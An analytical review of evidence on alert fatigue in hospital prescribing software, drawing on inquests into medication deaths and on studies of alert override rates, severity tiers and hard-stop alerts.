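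A pharmacist thought the dose looked high and checked a reference book, but misread 15,000 as 1,500. Several nurses also questioned the dose but went ahead because they understood that the pharmacy had approved it, and because the doctor had typed "as per discussion with haematology" beside the order. The blood specialists had in fact agreed to the correct dose. Felicity received five overdoses before another nurse noticed an unusual box of the drug and recalculated the dose. A scan then showed a new bleed in her brain.

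Pharmacists and nurses let Felicity's order through even without an alert to distract them, so the similar failure in Lau's case is weak evidence that alerts had worn down anyone's attention. An alert might not have saved Felicity, though. In 2013, a doctor and a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, dismissed overdose alerts for a teenager, who then received 38.5 antibiotic tablets instead of one. Moore lists this error in a handout on drug safety.

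Sometimes an alert is missing because the hospital has not turned it on. Paula Hughes, 55, died in London in January 2022 after receiving too much acetaminophen. A doctor had prescribed it when she was already taking co-codamol, which also contains acetaminophen. Two doctors, two nurses and a pharmacist missed the duplication, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose*. The coroner's report, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Paula Doreen*, says the software offered a check for duplicates, but the hospital had not adopted it. In its response, NHS England said there was a reasonable likelihood that the alert would have prevented the error, but it also warned about alert fatigue.

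An interaction alert at Darlington Memorial Hospital in northern England had stayed switched off because of that concern. Gillian Peacock, who took digoxin for an irregular heartbeat, went into the hospital with a chest infection in February 2023. A doctor prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise digoxin to a toxic level. The coroner, Thompson (2024), reports in *Gillian Peacock* that a pharmacist wrote in Peacock's notes on March 1 that she needed either another drug or monitoring. The doctors treating her did not see the note, partly because her record contained a "huge" number of entries. Nobody checked her digoxin level until March 7, when it was high. She died the next day, though Thompson could not determine whether the drugs had contributed.

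County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust (2024), which runs the hospital, said in its reply that the pharmacist had also told the medical team in person. If so, the crowded record does not fully explain why nobody acted. The trust's software was already showing about 250,000 alerts a month, 44 percent of them about medication and prescribing. The trust had turned on alerts for about 11,200 interactions in the most severe of four grades. Digoxin with clarithromycin was in the next grade, which covered another 23,400 interactions. The trust had left that whole grade off to avoid alert fatigue. After the inquest, it set up a group to decide whether any interactions in that grade should trigger an alert.

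Inquests tend to make a strong case for adding alerts, because a coroner sees one death and one missing warning, but not the extra alerts that other patients on the same drugs would set off. In some cases, though, nobody had chosen to leave the alert out. Danbury (2023), in *Susan Gladstone*, found that an interaction between warfarin and the painkiller tramadol had caused a fatal brain bleed. The prescriber got no warning, and the standard British drug reference did not list the interaction. Chloe Burgess died after taking amitriptyline, paroxetine and ivabradine together for four years. Chemist+Druggist's *Pharmacy systems under scrutiny after drug interaction 'sudden death'* reports that the combination did not set off an alert in the software used by general practices or pharmacists.

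## Does a larger number of alerts reduce attention to each one?

Two large US studies found that clinicians respond to a smaller share of clinical reminders when they see more of them. Neither study shows the same for dose or interaction alerts. Prescribers already override so many interaction alerts that the share they accept cannot fall much further. Where the share does fall, the reason may be that the added alerts deserve less attention than the earlier ones.

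### Five explanations for a high override rate

Researchers define "alert fatigue" in different ways. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of allergy alerts, uses the term when physicians gradually stop responding to one type of alert because they keep seeing it. Van der Sijs defines it as a mental state that arises when alerts take up too much time and energy, and that can lead prescribers to override relevant alerts without good reason, along with irrelevant ones.

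Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that the two processes call for different remedies. If prescribers have too many alerts to sort through at once, a hospital should show fewer. If they have grown used to an old alert, the hospital could retire it or change how it looks.

The table lists five possible explanations for a high override rate. Its example of a true warning is the alert about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

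| Explanation | What happens | When the warfarin alert gets less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | The prescriber has more information than time to sort it | When several other alerts appear at once, or the patient's case is complicated |
| Desensitization | An alert loses its effect as the prescriber gets used to it | After months of seeing the same alert, even if few others appear |
| Learned distrust | The prescriber learns how often alerts are right and responds about that often | When most earlier alerts were false, whether there were many or few |
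| Habit | The prescriber closes the box without thinking | When the alert looks like the ones the prescriber always dismisses |
| Correct dismissal | The prescriber recognizes bad alerts and dismisses them | Never, because bad alerts do not change how the prescriber treats a good one |

All five can produce the same override rate. A prescriber who has learned that one alert in ten is correct may heed about one in ten, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If the prescriber picks which alerts to heed at random, they miss most of the correct ones but have the same override rate as someone who overrides only the incorrect ones.

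### Reminders in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues looked for overload and desensitization in the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these 112 clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 drug alerts, all about interactions or allergies.

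Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of their reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, the acceptance rate was 30 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 40 percent). For example, if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20 percent of them, those with four would accept 14 percent. The 30 percent figure does not apply to drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues consider this result consistent with overload, but much of it could arise without any loss of attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. Suppose the clinic adds one more that nobody ever accepts, and clinicians treat the others exactly as before. They then accept the same number of reminders out of a larger total:

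new acceptance rate / old acceptance rate = 3.2 / 4.2 = 0.76

The acceptance rate falls by 24 percent, which is well within the confidence interval.

A second finding, about repeated alerts, has the same problem. Ancker and colleagues could not check by hand which of more than a million alerts were useful, so as a proxy for useless alerts they counted those that the same clinician had already received for the same patient within a year. At the median, repeats made up 26 percent of a clinician's reminders and 32 percent of the drug alerts (the paper's abstract reverses these figures). For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats, clinicians accepted 10 percent fewer reminders. But a rise from 26 to 31 percent also leaves about 7 percent fewer first-time reminders. If clinicians never accepted repeats, that alone would explain most of the fall in acceptance.

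For drug alerts, the study could not show a clear effect in either direction. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them, and the median clinician's acceptance rate rounded to zero. Each extra drug alert per visit was associated with a 31 percent lower acceptance rate before adjustment for other factors and a 39 percent higher rate after adjustment. The confidence interval for the adjusted estimate ran from less than half the original rate to more than four times it.

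Some results don't fit well with the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, when overload should have led them to accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects something they did not measure, such as patients who take many drugs. They also found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This is weaker evidence against overload, because annual totals mostly distinguish full-time clinicians from part-time ones, who can be just as rushed during the hours they work.

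Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts, more than four times the physicians' rate of 0.2 percent. The difference remained after adjusting for how many alerts they saw and how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, the difference comes from how clinicians judge the alerts rather than how many they see.

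### One depression alert at UCLA

An acceptance rate for all reminders changes whenever the mix of reminders changes. *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by following a single alert. At UCLA Health, a passive alert appeared when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. The physician could use it to add a diagnosis, open guidance or record the next step, and any of these counted as a response. The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians between September 2017 and February 2021.

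Murad and colleagues divided the visits into four groups by the number of alerts the physician had seen in the previous 90 days. They did not count medication alerts.

| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Odds of responding, compared with the lowest group |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 1 |
| 125 to 333 | 1.12 |
| 334 to 720 | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 0.38 |

An odds ratio of 0.38 is a large difference. If physicians in the lowest group responded at half of their visits, those in the highest group would respond at about 28 percent of theirs. Response rates did not decline between the two lowest groups, so a moderate number of alerts may do no harm.

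Other alerts at the same visit had less effect on responses than the number seen over the previous three months. With three or more other alerts at the visit, the odds that a physician responded to the depression alert were 0.78 times the odds with none. This effect was clear only among physicians in the two middle groups. Those who had seen the most alerts rarely responded, and did so at about the same rate with or without other alerts. If overload at the visit were the main problem, the other alerts at that visit should have had the stronger effect. The results fit habit or learned distrust better, because both build up over time.

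The timing also suggests that competing alerts reduced attention to the depression alerts. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts at these visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Physicians had been responding to 50 to 60 percent of the depression alerts each month, and the rate then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020, so neither event can have started it.

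Murad and colleagues got similar results in an analysis that removed lasting differences between physicians, so the fall does not simply reflect unresponsive doctors who happened to receive many alerts. But they did not adjust for the date of the visit, and physicians were seeing more alerts of other kinds as the depression alert got older. Some of the effect could therefore be desensitization to that one alert, although the steady response rate before June 2019 makes this less likely.

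A physician may also have treated a patient's depression without clicking on the alert. The study counted that as no response, so fewer clicks may not have meant worse care.

### The same alert, month after month

Desensitization should be easiest to see when a hospital introduces a new alert and tracks how clinicians respond. Ancker and colleagues tracked monthly acceptance rates for six new reminders among 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination in patients over 65, probably because patients who came in later in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. The sample was small, and none of the reminders were drug alerts.

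*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that physicians responded less over time to alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial. Ancker and colleagues report that the response rate in this study fell by about 2.7 percent a week, from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. These figures are inconsistent, because a weekly fall of 2.7 percent would leave the rate at about 19 percent. A fall to 35 percent is about 1 percent a week, so the 2.7 percent probably refers to a longer interval. Either way, physicians were still responding to about a third of the alerts at the end of the period.

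A more recent trial of limiting fluid intake used alerts to clinicians to recruit patients with heart failure. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026) reports that 216 clinicians received 1,191 alerts and enrolled patients at 23 of 145 eligible admissions. On days when clinicians saw a trial alert, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones. Patients who joined the trial had typically triggered two trial alerts beforehand. The median for all patients was 12, or six after the researchers changed the protocol, so the later repeats seem to have led to few enrollments.

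Desensitization could explain that pattern, but a clinician who has decided that a patient is unsuitable also has no reason to change that decision at the sixth alert. The same doubt applies to repeated drug alerts in the New York clinics. When clinicians overrode an interaction or allergy alert and later saw it again for the same patient, they overrode it 99.9 percent of the time. When they had accepted it the first time, they overrode later ones 58.4 percent of the time. Clinicians may have dismissed repeats by habit, or they may have considered the first alert properly and seen no reason to change their minds.

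Longer records exist for allergy alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate at two US academic medical centers rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. Staff may have grown used to the alerts, but the allergy lists and the software could also have changed, and a rise of about four points is small over nine years.

### Volume and override rates for drug alerts

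If a large number of alerts wears prescribers down, hospitals that show more drug alerts should have higher override rates. In her 2006 review, van der Sijs saw no such pattern. Six of the studies reported both figures:

| Study | Kinds of alert | Alerts per 100 orders | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalmeijer, Amsterdam hospital | Interactions, overdoses, duplicates | 36 | 90% |
| Taylor, Montreal primary care | Seven kinds, including interactions and doses | 30 | 55% |
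| Nightingale, Birmingham hospital | Interactions, overdoses, contraindications | 20 | 90% |
| Weingart, Boston primary care | Interactions, allergies | 14 | 94% |
| Payne, Seattle hospital | Interactions, allergies | 11 | 78% |
| Oppenheim, New York hospital | Doses for patients with kidney disease | 11 | 68% |

The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.06, which is practically none. Van der Sijs thought the number of studies might be too small to reveal a link. The systems also differed in what they warned about, and a hospital with many useful alerts could easily have a lower override rate than one with a few useless ones.

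Bryant and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of alerts and the override rate in their study of 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts. When override rates are above 90 percent, chance can easily hide a real difference between physicians. Suppose every physician has a 5 percent chance of accepting each interaction alert and sees 40 of them. The average physician will accept two, but some will accept none and others five by luck alone, so their override rates will range from 87.5 to 100 percent.

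A better test for drug alerts is whether prescribers make more mistakes in responding to an important alert when others appear with it. In *Provider and pharmacist responses to warfarin drug–drug interaction alerts*, Miller, Boro and colleagues (2011) reviewed 18 months of critical interaction alerts for warfarin and judged whether prescribers and pharmacists had responded appropriately. According to Ancker and colleagues, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time.

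We would expect this result if prescribers were overloaded, but not if they were correctly dismissing alerts, because the mistakes concerned critical alerts. It is probably the most relevant finding on interaction alerts. But Ancker and colleagues class the study as small, and differences between patients may explain part of the result. A patient who takes warfarin and ten other drugs sets off more alerts than one who takes warfarin and one other drug. The first patient is also harder to treat, so the prescriber might make more mistakes even without the extra alerts.

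### What residents did in a simulation

Van der Sijs also watched doctors handle alerts and asked them about it immediately afterward. Eighteen residents in internal medicine and surgery at the Rotterdam hospital entered orders for six invented patients. The orders could set off 13 alerts, eight about interactions, three about overdoses and two about duplicate drugs. The correct response was to override seven of the alerts and change the order for the other six. To imitate a ward, the researchers made the room noisy and put the residents under time pressure. The residents believed they were testing how easy the software was to use.

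The researchers could classify 211 responses and judged 63 of them (30 percent) wrong, because the action, the reasoning or both were incorrect. They then sorted the mistakes by how the resident had reached the decision:

| How the resident decided | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Applied a familiar rule | 40 (63%) |
| Reasoned about an unfamiliar problem | 15 (24%) |
| Acted automatically, without conscious attention | 8 (13%) |

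Ancker and colleagues misreport this last figure as "8 of 211 alerts (13%)". The eight automatic mistakes were 13 percent of the 63 mistakes and about 4 percent of the 211 responses.

Most of the mistakes therefore came from residents who had thought about the alert, at least briefly, and got it wrong. Several said they would monitor the patient, for example, but named the wrong test. Three of the eight automatic mistakes reflect a problem with the display as much as with attention. They involved an alert about diclofenac, a painkiller, and paroxetine, an antidepressant, which appeared immediately after the resident had dismissed another alert in the same window. One surgical resident recalled pressing the button "and suddenly it was gone".

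The most common mistake suggests that learned distrust played a part. The software warned that captopril, a blood pressure drug, can cause a severe drop in blood pressure in a patient already taking the diuretic furosemide. The danger arises when captopril is added second, but the hospital's software showed the alert whichever drug came first. Residents were used to overriding it, usually correctly. In the simulation, captopril was the new drug and the dose was too high, but 15 of the 18 residents handled the alert wrongly. None of these mistakes was automatic, and 13 came from applying a familiar rule, such as that the two drugs are a standard combination.

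In contrast, all 18 residents correctly handled an order for digoxin, a heart drug, at a thousand times the intended dose. Fifteen of them corrected the order before the alert could appear. One resident said he cancelled orders only for overdose alerts and skipped the rest. These doctors treated some kinds of alert more seriously than others.

Five residents made comments that van der Sijs took as signs of alert fatigue, for example that they felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts. Another praised the alerts as a good feature of the software. But every resident faced the same cases, so the simulation could not show whether fewer alerts would have led to fewer mistakes.

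### How long clinicians look at an alert

Dwell time, the time between an alert's appearance and the click that closes it, reflects attention more directly than the override rate does. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured it for 1,226,644 interruptive alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. These alerts concerned missing information, billing, forgotten tasks and some safety matters. The researchers left out interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because they could not time them accurately.

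Clinicians closed 67 percent of the alerts for hospital inpatients in under three seconds. One of the most common alerts was a 36-word notice that nobody had entered a dosing weight for the patient. It takes nine seconds to read at a normal speed of about four words per second. Most clinicians probably recognized such messages instead of reading them.

However, recognizing an alert can be enough to decide how to respond. Inpatient clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel or close one, so a quick click did not mean they had rejected the advice. They spent longer on safety alerts, a median of 5.2 seconds compared with 2.6 for other alerts. This may be partly because safety alerts were rarer and more often required a typed answer or a changed order.

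Clinicians responded faster as they got used to a new alert at Duke. The alert, for uncontrolled blood pressure, prompted physicians to choose or type an explanation. Its median dwell time was ten seconds in the first two months, then fell to six seconds in the third month and stayed there. Desensitization could explain the drop, but so could practice at filling in the form. The drop looks more like practice because it leveled off, whereas a loss of attention should continue.

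The median clinician saw 12 of these alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them. But 5 percent of clinicians saw 41 percent of the alerts, averaging 169 a month, so studies that report only figures for the typical clinician could miss those most at risk of overload.

#### An experiment with students

Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, varied the number of alerts shown to 127 university students who had never used ordering software. Each student entered 60 drug orders for fictional patients. Depending on the group, alerts appeared for 10, 50 or 80 percent of the orders (about 6, 30 or 48 alerts). Within each group, some students got mostly relevant alerts and others mostly irrelevant ones. All the students then entered the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of them relevant.

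| Alerts in the first part | Median time on each later alert | Later alerts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| On 10% of orders | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
| On 50% of orders | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| On 80% of orders | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on each later one, but they did not make more mistakes. Baysari and colleagues suggest the students had learned that spending time on alerts was unnecessary. Practice explains the result equally well, because someone who has already dealt with 48 alerts knows better where to look on the screen than someone who has dealt with six. The unchanged accuracy supports practice over inattention.

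The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference to how long the students looked or how well they did. This is only weak evidence against learned distrust, because the students had little chance to learn how reliable the alerts were. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, and most of them could not have judged the drugs for themselves. An experienced doctor, by contrast, knows at once that a warning about a drug the patient stopped last week is useless.

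Observations on real wards are less reassuring. In an earlier study, Baysari and colleagues followed hospital doctors on ward rounds, where about half of all drug orders set off at least one alert. The doctors overrode most of these alerts and rarely read the text. This is good evidence that doctors pay little attention to alerts where they are very common, but the study had no comparison ward with fewer alerts, so it does not show that the number of alerts was the cause.

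### How to measure alert fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched for agreed ways of measuring alert fatigue and found almost none. Of 22 systematic reviews about alerts, only one defined fatigue in a way researchers could measure, and it used the number of alerts as the measure. That definition can't be used to test whether more alerts reduce attention to each one, because it already treats more alerts as more fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

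Ray and colleagues also argue that fatigue alone can't easily explain the differences between types of alert. They cite the outpatient study led by Nanji, in which inappropriate overrides were most common for interaction alerts, even though prescribers did not override those alerts most often overall. If fatigue were the only cause, prescribers should dismiss every type at a similar rate. They may instead have read the interaction alerts and underestimated the danger, perhaps because the alerts did not make it clear. In that case, explaining the danger better would help more than showing fewer alerts.

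The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A tired prescriber can still tell an overdose alert from an interaction alert at a glance, as the Rotterdam residents did, and dismiss only the interaction alert unread. Override rates can therefore differ between alert types even when prescribers are fatigued. Similar rates would not prove fatigue either, because all the types of alert might be equally poor.

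Ray and colleagues propose as a better measure a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet tested this measure, which researchers could do by checking whether the fall follows a rise in the number of alerts or occurs alongside signs of mental overload or distrust.

The proposal has a weakness, because it counts overriding a false alert as an appropriate response. In the earlier example, where nine of 108 alerts were true, a prescriber who dismisses every alert unread still responds appropriately to 92 percent. If the hospital adds 99 more false alerts, the figure rises to 96 percent, even though the prescriber still misses every real danger. Counting only the responses to true alerts would solve this.

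Finding a baseline is also difficult, because most prescribers have worked with alerts for years. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites, only three of whom had been at their current hospital for less than two months. Interviews like these, and the ones Khan and Schnipper held in Boston, can show how alerts feel to the people who receive them, but doctors cannot describe alerts they failed to notice. Some of the Rotterdam residents could not even remember alerts they had dismissed minutes before.

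#### An experiment that could decide

A hospital could separate most of the explanations with a randomized trial. It would choose a short list of alerts for interactions and doses that experts consider dangerous for nearly every patient, and keep showing them to all prescribers in the same form. It would then randomly assign teams of prescribers to three groups. The first group would also see all the usual lesser alerts, the second would see a random half of them, and the third would see the same number as the second, but with the alerts that were most often false removed.

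Researchers would compare how often each group wrongly overrode an alert on the short list. If prescribers were only dismissing bad alerts correctly, all three groups would make mistakes at the same rate. If the number of alerts caused overload, both reduced groups would make fewer mistakes. If distrust was the problem, the group with the more accurate alerts would make the fewest, even though it saw as many alerts as the group with random removals. The experiment would need to last a year or more, since the decline at UCLA took many months and a recovery might be just as slow.

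Most of the work would be reviewing patients' records. Each group would need about 385 true warnings to detect an increase from 40 to 50 percent in the share that prescribers heed. At Erlangen, about 16 percent of the alerts that pharmacists checked mattered for the patient. At that rate, reviewers would have to check about 2,400 alerts in each group, and more if most of the alerts came from a few teams, because responses from the same team tend to be alike. A well-chosen short list of alerts would contain a higher share of true warnings, so reviewers would have fewer to check.

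## Do severity tiers and forced stops get serious alerts heeded?

The two main ways to make a serious alert stand out are tiering, which displays it differently from minor alerts, and a hard stop, which the prescriber cannot override alone. Hard stops change the most orders, but they leave prescribers no choice, so their success is weak evidence that prescribers paid attention. Tiering probably makes prescribers heed more of the serious interaction alerts they can still override. The evidence comes from comparing different hospitals or software, so other differences may explain part of the effect.

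### How a tiered system handles an order

When Brigham and Women's Hospital introduced interaction alerts in 1996, it showed them all the same way. Prescribers could override any alert but had to type a reason. In 2001 the hospital's parent group, Partners HealthCare, introduced a version with three severity levels. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno 2006) describes how this version worked and counts its alerts over a year at 31 adult primary care practices.

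A committee reviewed the table of interactions, gave each one a level, and sought agreement from clinical leaders at the group's hospitals. When a prescriber selected a drug, the software looked up the level of any interaction and displayed the alert accordingly:

| Level | What appeared | What the prescriber had to do | Alerts in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, life-threatening | Pop-up that blocked the order | Give up one of the two drugs | 73 (0.4%) |
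| 2, less dangerous | Pop-up | Give up one drug, or choose or type a reason for keeping both | 3,770 (22.7%) |
| 3, least dangerous | Text on the prescribing screen | Nothing | 12,760 (76.9%) |

At level 1, the prescriber could not continue with the new order without agreeing to stop the existing drug. The software then wrote an order to discontinue that drug, and the prescriber had to confirm it. The most common level 1 alerts were for combining sildenafil, a drug for erectile dysfunction, with a nitrate, a drug for chest pain. Together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Clinicians gave up the sildenafil more often than the nitrate.

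All 16,603 alerts would have interrupted somebody without tiers, but fewer than a quarter did. Hard stops were especially rare, at about one a year for every 21 clinicians who saw any interaction alert.

### Who decides which interactions are serious?

Severity tiers depend on how interactions are graded, and experts don't fully agree on what a grade should measure. The panel that advised Phansalkar and colleagues thought severity should reflect the risk of giving two drugs together, weighed against the benefit. But the benefit depends on the patient, and the companies that sell interaction tables know nothing about the patient. One panelist argued that an interaction should count as more severe when a good substitute exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. By that standard, a pair's grade could change when a new drug comes on the market, even if the interaction is no more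 or less dangerous than before.

According to Wright and colleagues, experts agree about the most and least dangerous interactions but not about many of those in between. This helps explain why one commercial database can rate almost four times as many anticoagulant interactions "major" as another. Ratings can also change within a single hospital group. In 2004, Partners put warfarin with the antibiotic levofloxacin at level 3, where it produced more messages than any other pair. Ten years later, the group's software treated the pair as level 2, and prescribers had to give a reason to go ahead.

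Hospitals that switch to a vendor's table can also lose alerts they considered essential. Brigham's old software never let prescribers combine eplerenone and spironolactone, two related diuretics that raise blood potassium. Wright and colleagues' comparison of the most common alerts lists no interaction alerts for that pair in the software's commercial replacement.

Experts have drawn up lists to settle at least the clearest cases. In 2012, Phansalkar's group asked a panel that included vendors, hospitals and government agencies which interactions every ordering system should warn about. The panel considered 31 candidates and approved 15, all combinations it thought patients should not take. The following year the group published a second list, of 33 interactions between drug classes whose alerts do not need to interrupt anyone. For that list they studied 4,077 drug pairs that had set off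 158,794 alerts in six months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. The 33 interactions accounted for 36 percent of the interaction alerts at one institution, so making them passive there would remove about a third of those interruptions while leaving the information on the screen.

Hospitals may not use a list even after it is published. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* reports tests of the high-priority list with simulated orders in 19 systems at 13 US sites. Overall, only 69 percent of the listed pairs produced an alert, with results ranging from 27 to 93 percent. Results differed even between hospitals with software from the same company, so local choices must explain some of the gaps. The sites were a convenience sample, but there is no obvious reason why that would exaggerate how often alerts were missing.

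### Two hospitals, one with tiers

The best-known evidence for tiering comes from a 2009 study in which Paterno and colleagues compared inpatient alerts at two hospitals. One hospital used the three levels described above. At the other, every interaction alert interrupted the prescriber, who could override any of them.

*Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a 2007 conference, shows that prescribers accepted 100 percent of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34 percent at the hospital without them. The severe alerts at the first hospital were hard stops, so the rate there would have been 100 percent even if no prescriber had read them.

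The moderate alerts are more informative, since prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers accepted 29 percent of these alerts at the hospital with tiers and 11 percent at the one without (10 percent according to Wright and colleagues). The explanation suggested on the slide is that fewer interruptions caused less alert fatigue. That is plausible, but the tiers also changed how the moderate alerts looked compared with the others. The hospitals also had different prescribers and patients, and with only one hospital in each group, we can't tell how much of the gap predated the tiers.

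Every alert at the untiered hospital interrupted the prescriber, but prescribers accepted the most severe alerts about three times as often as the moderate ones, so they were not simply dismissing everything. They still overrode two-thirds of the alerts about orders that the other hospital considered too dangerous to leave to the prescriber.

Results from the Partners clinics look better than those from either hospital. Shah and colleagues reported in 2006 that clinicians in 31 Boston-area practices accepted 67 percent of interruptive alerts after the group limited interruptions to the more serious hazards. That figure includes warnings about pregnancy, other diseases and laboratory results, among others. For interaction alerts alone, Paterno found that clinicians accepted 46 percent of those at level 2. Neither study had a comparison group without tiers.

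The high acceptance does not seem to have lasted. In the final six months of the old software, in 2014 and 2015, clinicians at Brigham's outpatient practices accepted 29.3 percent of the middle-level alerts. Acceptance of the alert for combining the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine with the painkiller tramadol fell from 63 percent (181 of 289) in the earlier period to 36 percent (99 of 277) in the later one. The alert interrupted prescribers and required a reason in both periods, so tiering by itself did not keep acceptance up.

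Prescribers may have grown used to the alert over ten years, or learned that most patients tolerated the combination. But the later figures also cover a different set of clinics, which could account for much of the fall, since specialists may have more reason than family doctors to use both drugs.

### Labels without consequences

When Brigham replaced its own software with Epic in 2015, it went from strong tiers to weak ones. The new system still sorted interactions into three grades but distinguished them only by color, icon and label. Wright and colleagues note that Epic could not be set up to show hard stops or passive interaction alerts at the time.

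| Setting | Design | Most severe alerts accepted | Moderate alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with tiers | Hard stop, then soft stop | 100% | 29% |
| Hospital without tiers | All soft stops | 34% | 11% |
| Brigham clinics, old software | Hard stop, then soft stop | 100% | 29.3% |
| Brigham clinics, Epic | All soft stops, labeled by severity | 8.4% | 7.5% |

Prescribers using Epic accepted alerts in the top severity tier barely more often than those in the middle tier, so the labels did little to direct their attention. The three-state study of clinic prescribers described earlier found a similarly small gap. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts that study's findings with Paterno's.

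The vendor's top grade also covered different interactions than the hospital's had. Five pairs that the old software had blocked remained in the top grade in Epic, four of them involving the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Across these five pairs, prescribers accepted 28 of 173 alerts, or 16 percent. That is twice the rate for the whole grade, which suggests that they recognized some of the most dangerous combinations. They still overrode the other 145 alerts, although the hospital's experts had said nobody should combine these drugs.

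Some of those overrides may have been safe. A doctor who prescribes a week of clarithromycin can tell the patient to stop taking simvastatin until the course is over, but the software would still record an override because both drugs stay on the patient's medication list. Wright and colleagues did not check whether this happened, or whether patients stopped taking a drug after a prescriber accepted an alert.

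They concluded that the loss of strong tiers was probably the largest single reason acceptance fell. Their main support was Paterno's 2009 study, which they describe as measuring one system before and after it gained tiers. The study actually compared two hospitals, so it can't rule out lasting differences between them and is weaker support than they suggest.

The table also casts doubt on their conclusion. Prescribers could override every alert at both the hospital without tiers and the Brigham clinics with Epic, yet they accepted 34 percent of the most severe alerts at the hospital and 8.4 percent at the clinics. The lack of hard stops cannot explain that difference. More likely reasons are the vendor's broader top severity grade, the late timing of the alerts in Epic, and the option to override a whole batch with one click.

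*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a 2022 review, found only three studies that measured the effect of tiering. In the largest, with 50,788 interaction alerts from several sites, the odds of acceptance were 1.74 times as high for more severe alerts. If prescribers accepted 20 percent of alerts at one level, they would accept about 30 percent at the next more severe level. The same study found an odds ratio of 4.75 for better display, judged on features such as color and shape. The two ratios use different scales, so they don't show that display matters more than severity. Hospitals with well-designed displays may also have chosen their alerts more carefully.

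The other two studies each compared one hospital before and after a change. In one, acceptance increased after the hospital sorted its alerts into tiers by severity, but each period had only 90 to 200 alerts. In the other, prescribers were about four times as likely to accept an alert after the change. However, that hospital simultaneously changed the tiers, the display, the period over which the software checked for interactions, and the use of patient data, so it's impossible to tell how much the tiers contributed.

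### Blocking warfarin with an antibiotic

Of the studies Bell and colleagues reviewed, only one randomized trial tested something close to a hard stop for a drug interaction, in this case between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the trial worked and why it ended early.

Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some clinicians still prescribed both. In August 2006, researchers randomly assigned 985 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two of the university's hospitals to get a new alert. Another 986 received only the phone calls.

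Clinicians saw a warning that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. A clinician trying to order warfarin for a patient on the antibiotic had to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They gave this reason only seven times, so few can have given it falsely to get past the alert.

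Most clinicians in the trial never placed an order that would trigger the alert. In the alert group, 55 clinicians triggered 194 alerts for 52 patients. In the control group, 45 clinicians placed 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, for 44 patients. The researchers counted a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57 percent), compared with 20 of the 148 control-group orders (13.5 percent).

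Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who got the alert as 88 percent less likely to reorder. That figure fits the odds, not the probability:

odds ratio = (83 / 111) / (128 / 20) = 0.12

The share of orders that clinicians placed again fell by about half, from 86.5 to 43 percent. That is a large effect, but clinicians still reordered the drug within ten minutes after more than four in ten of the alerts, despite the word "prohibited".

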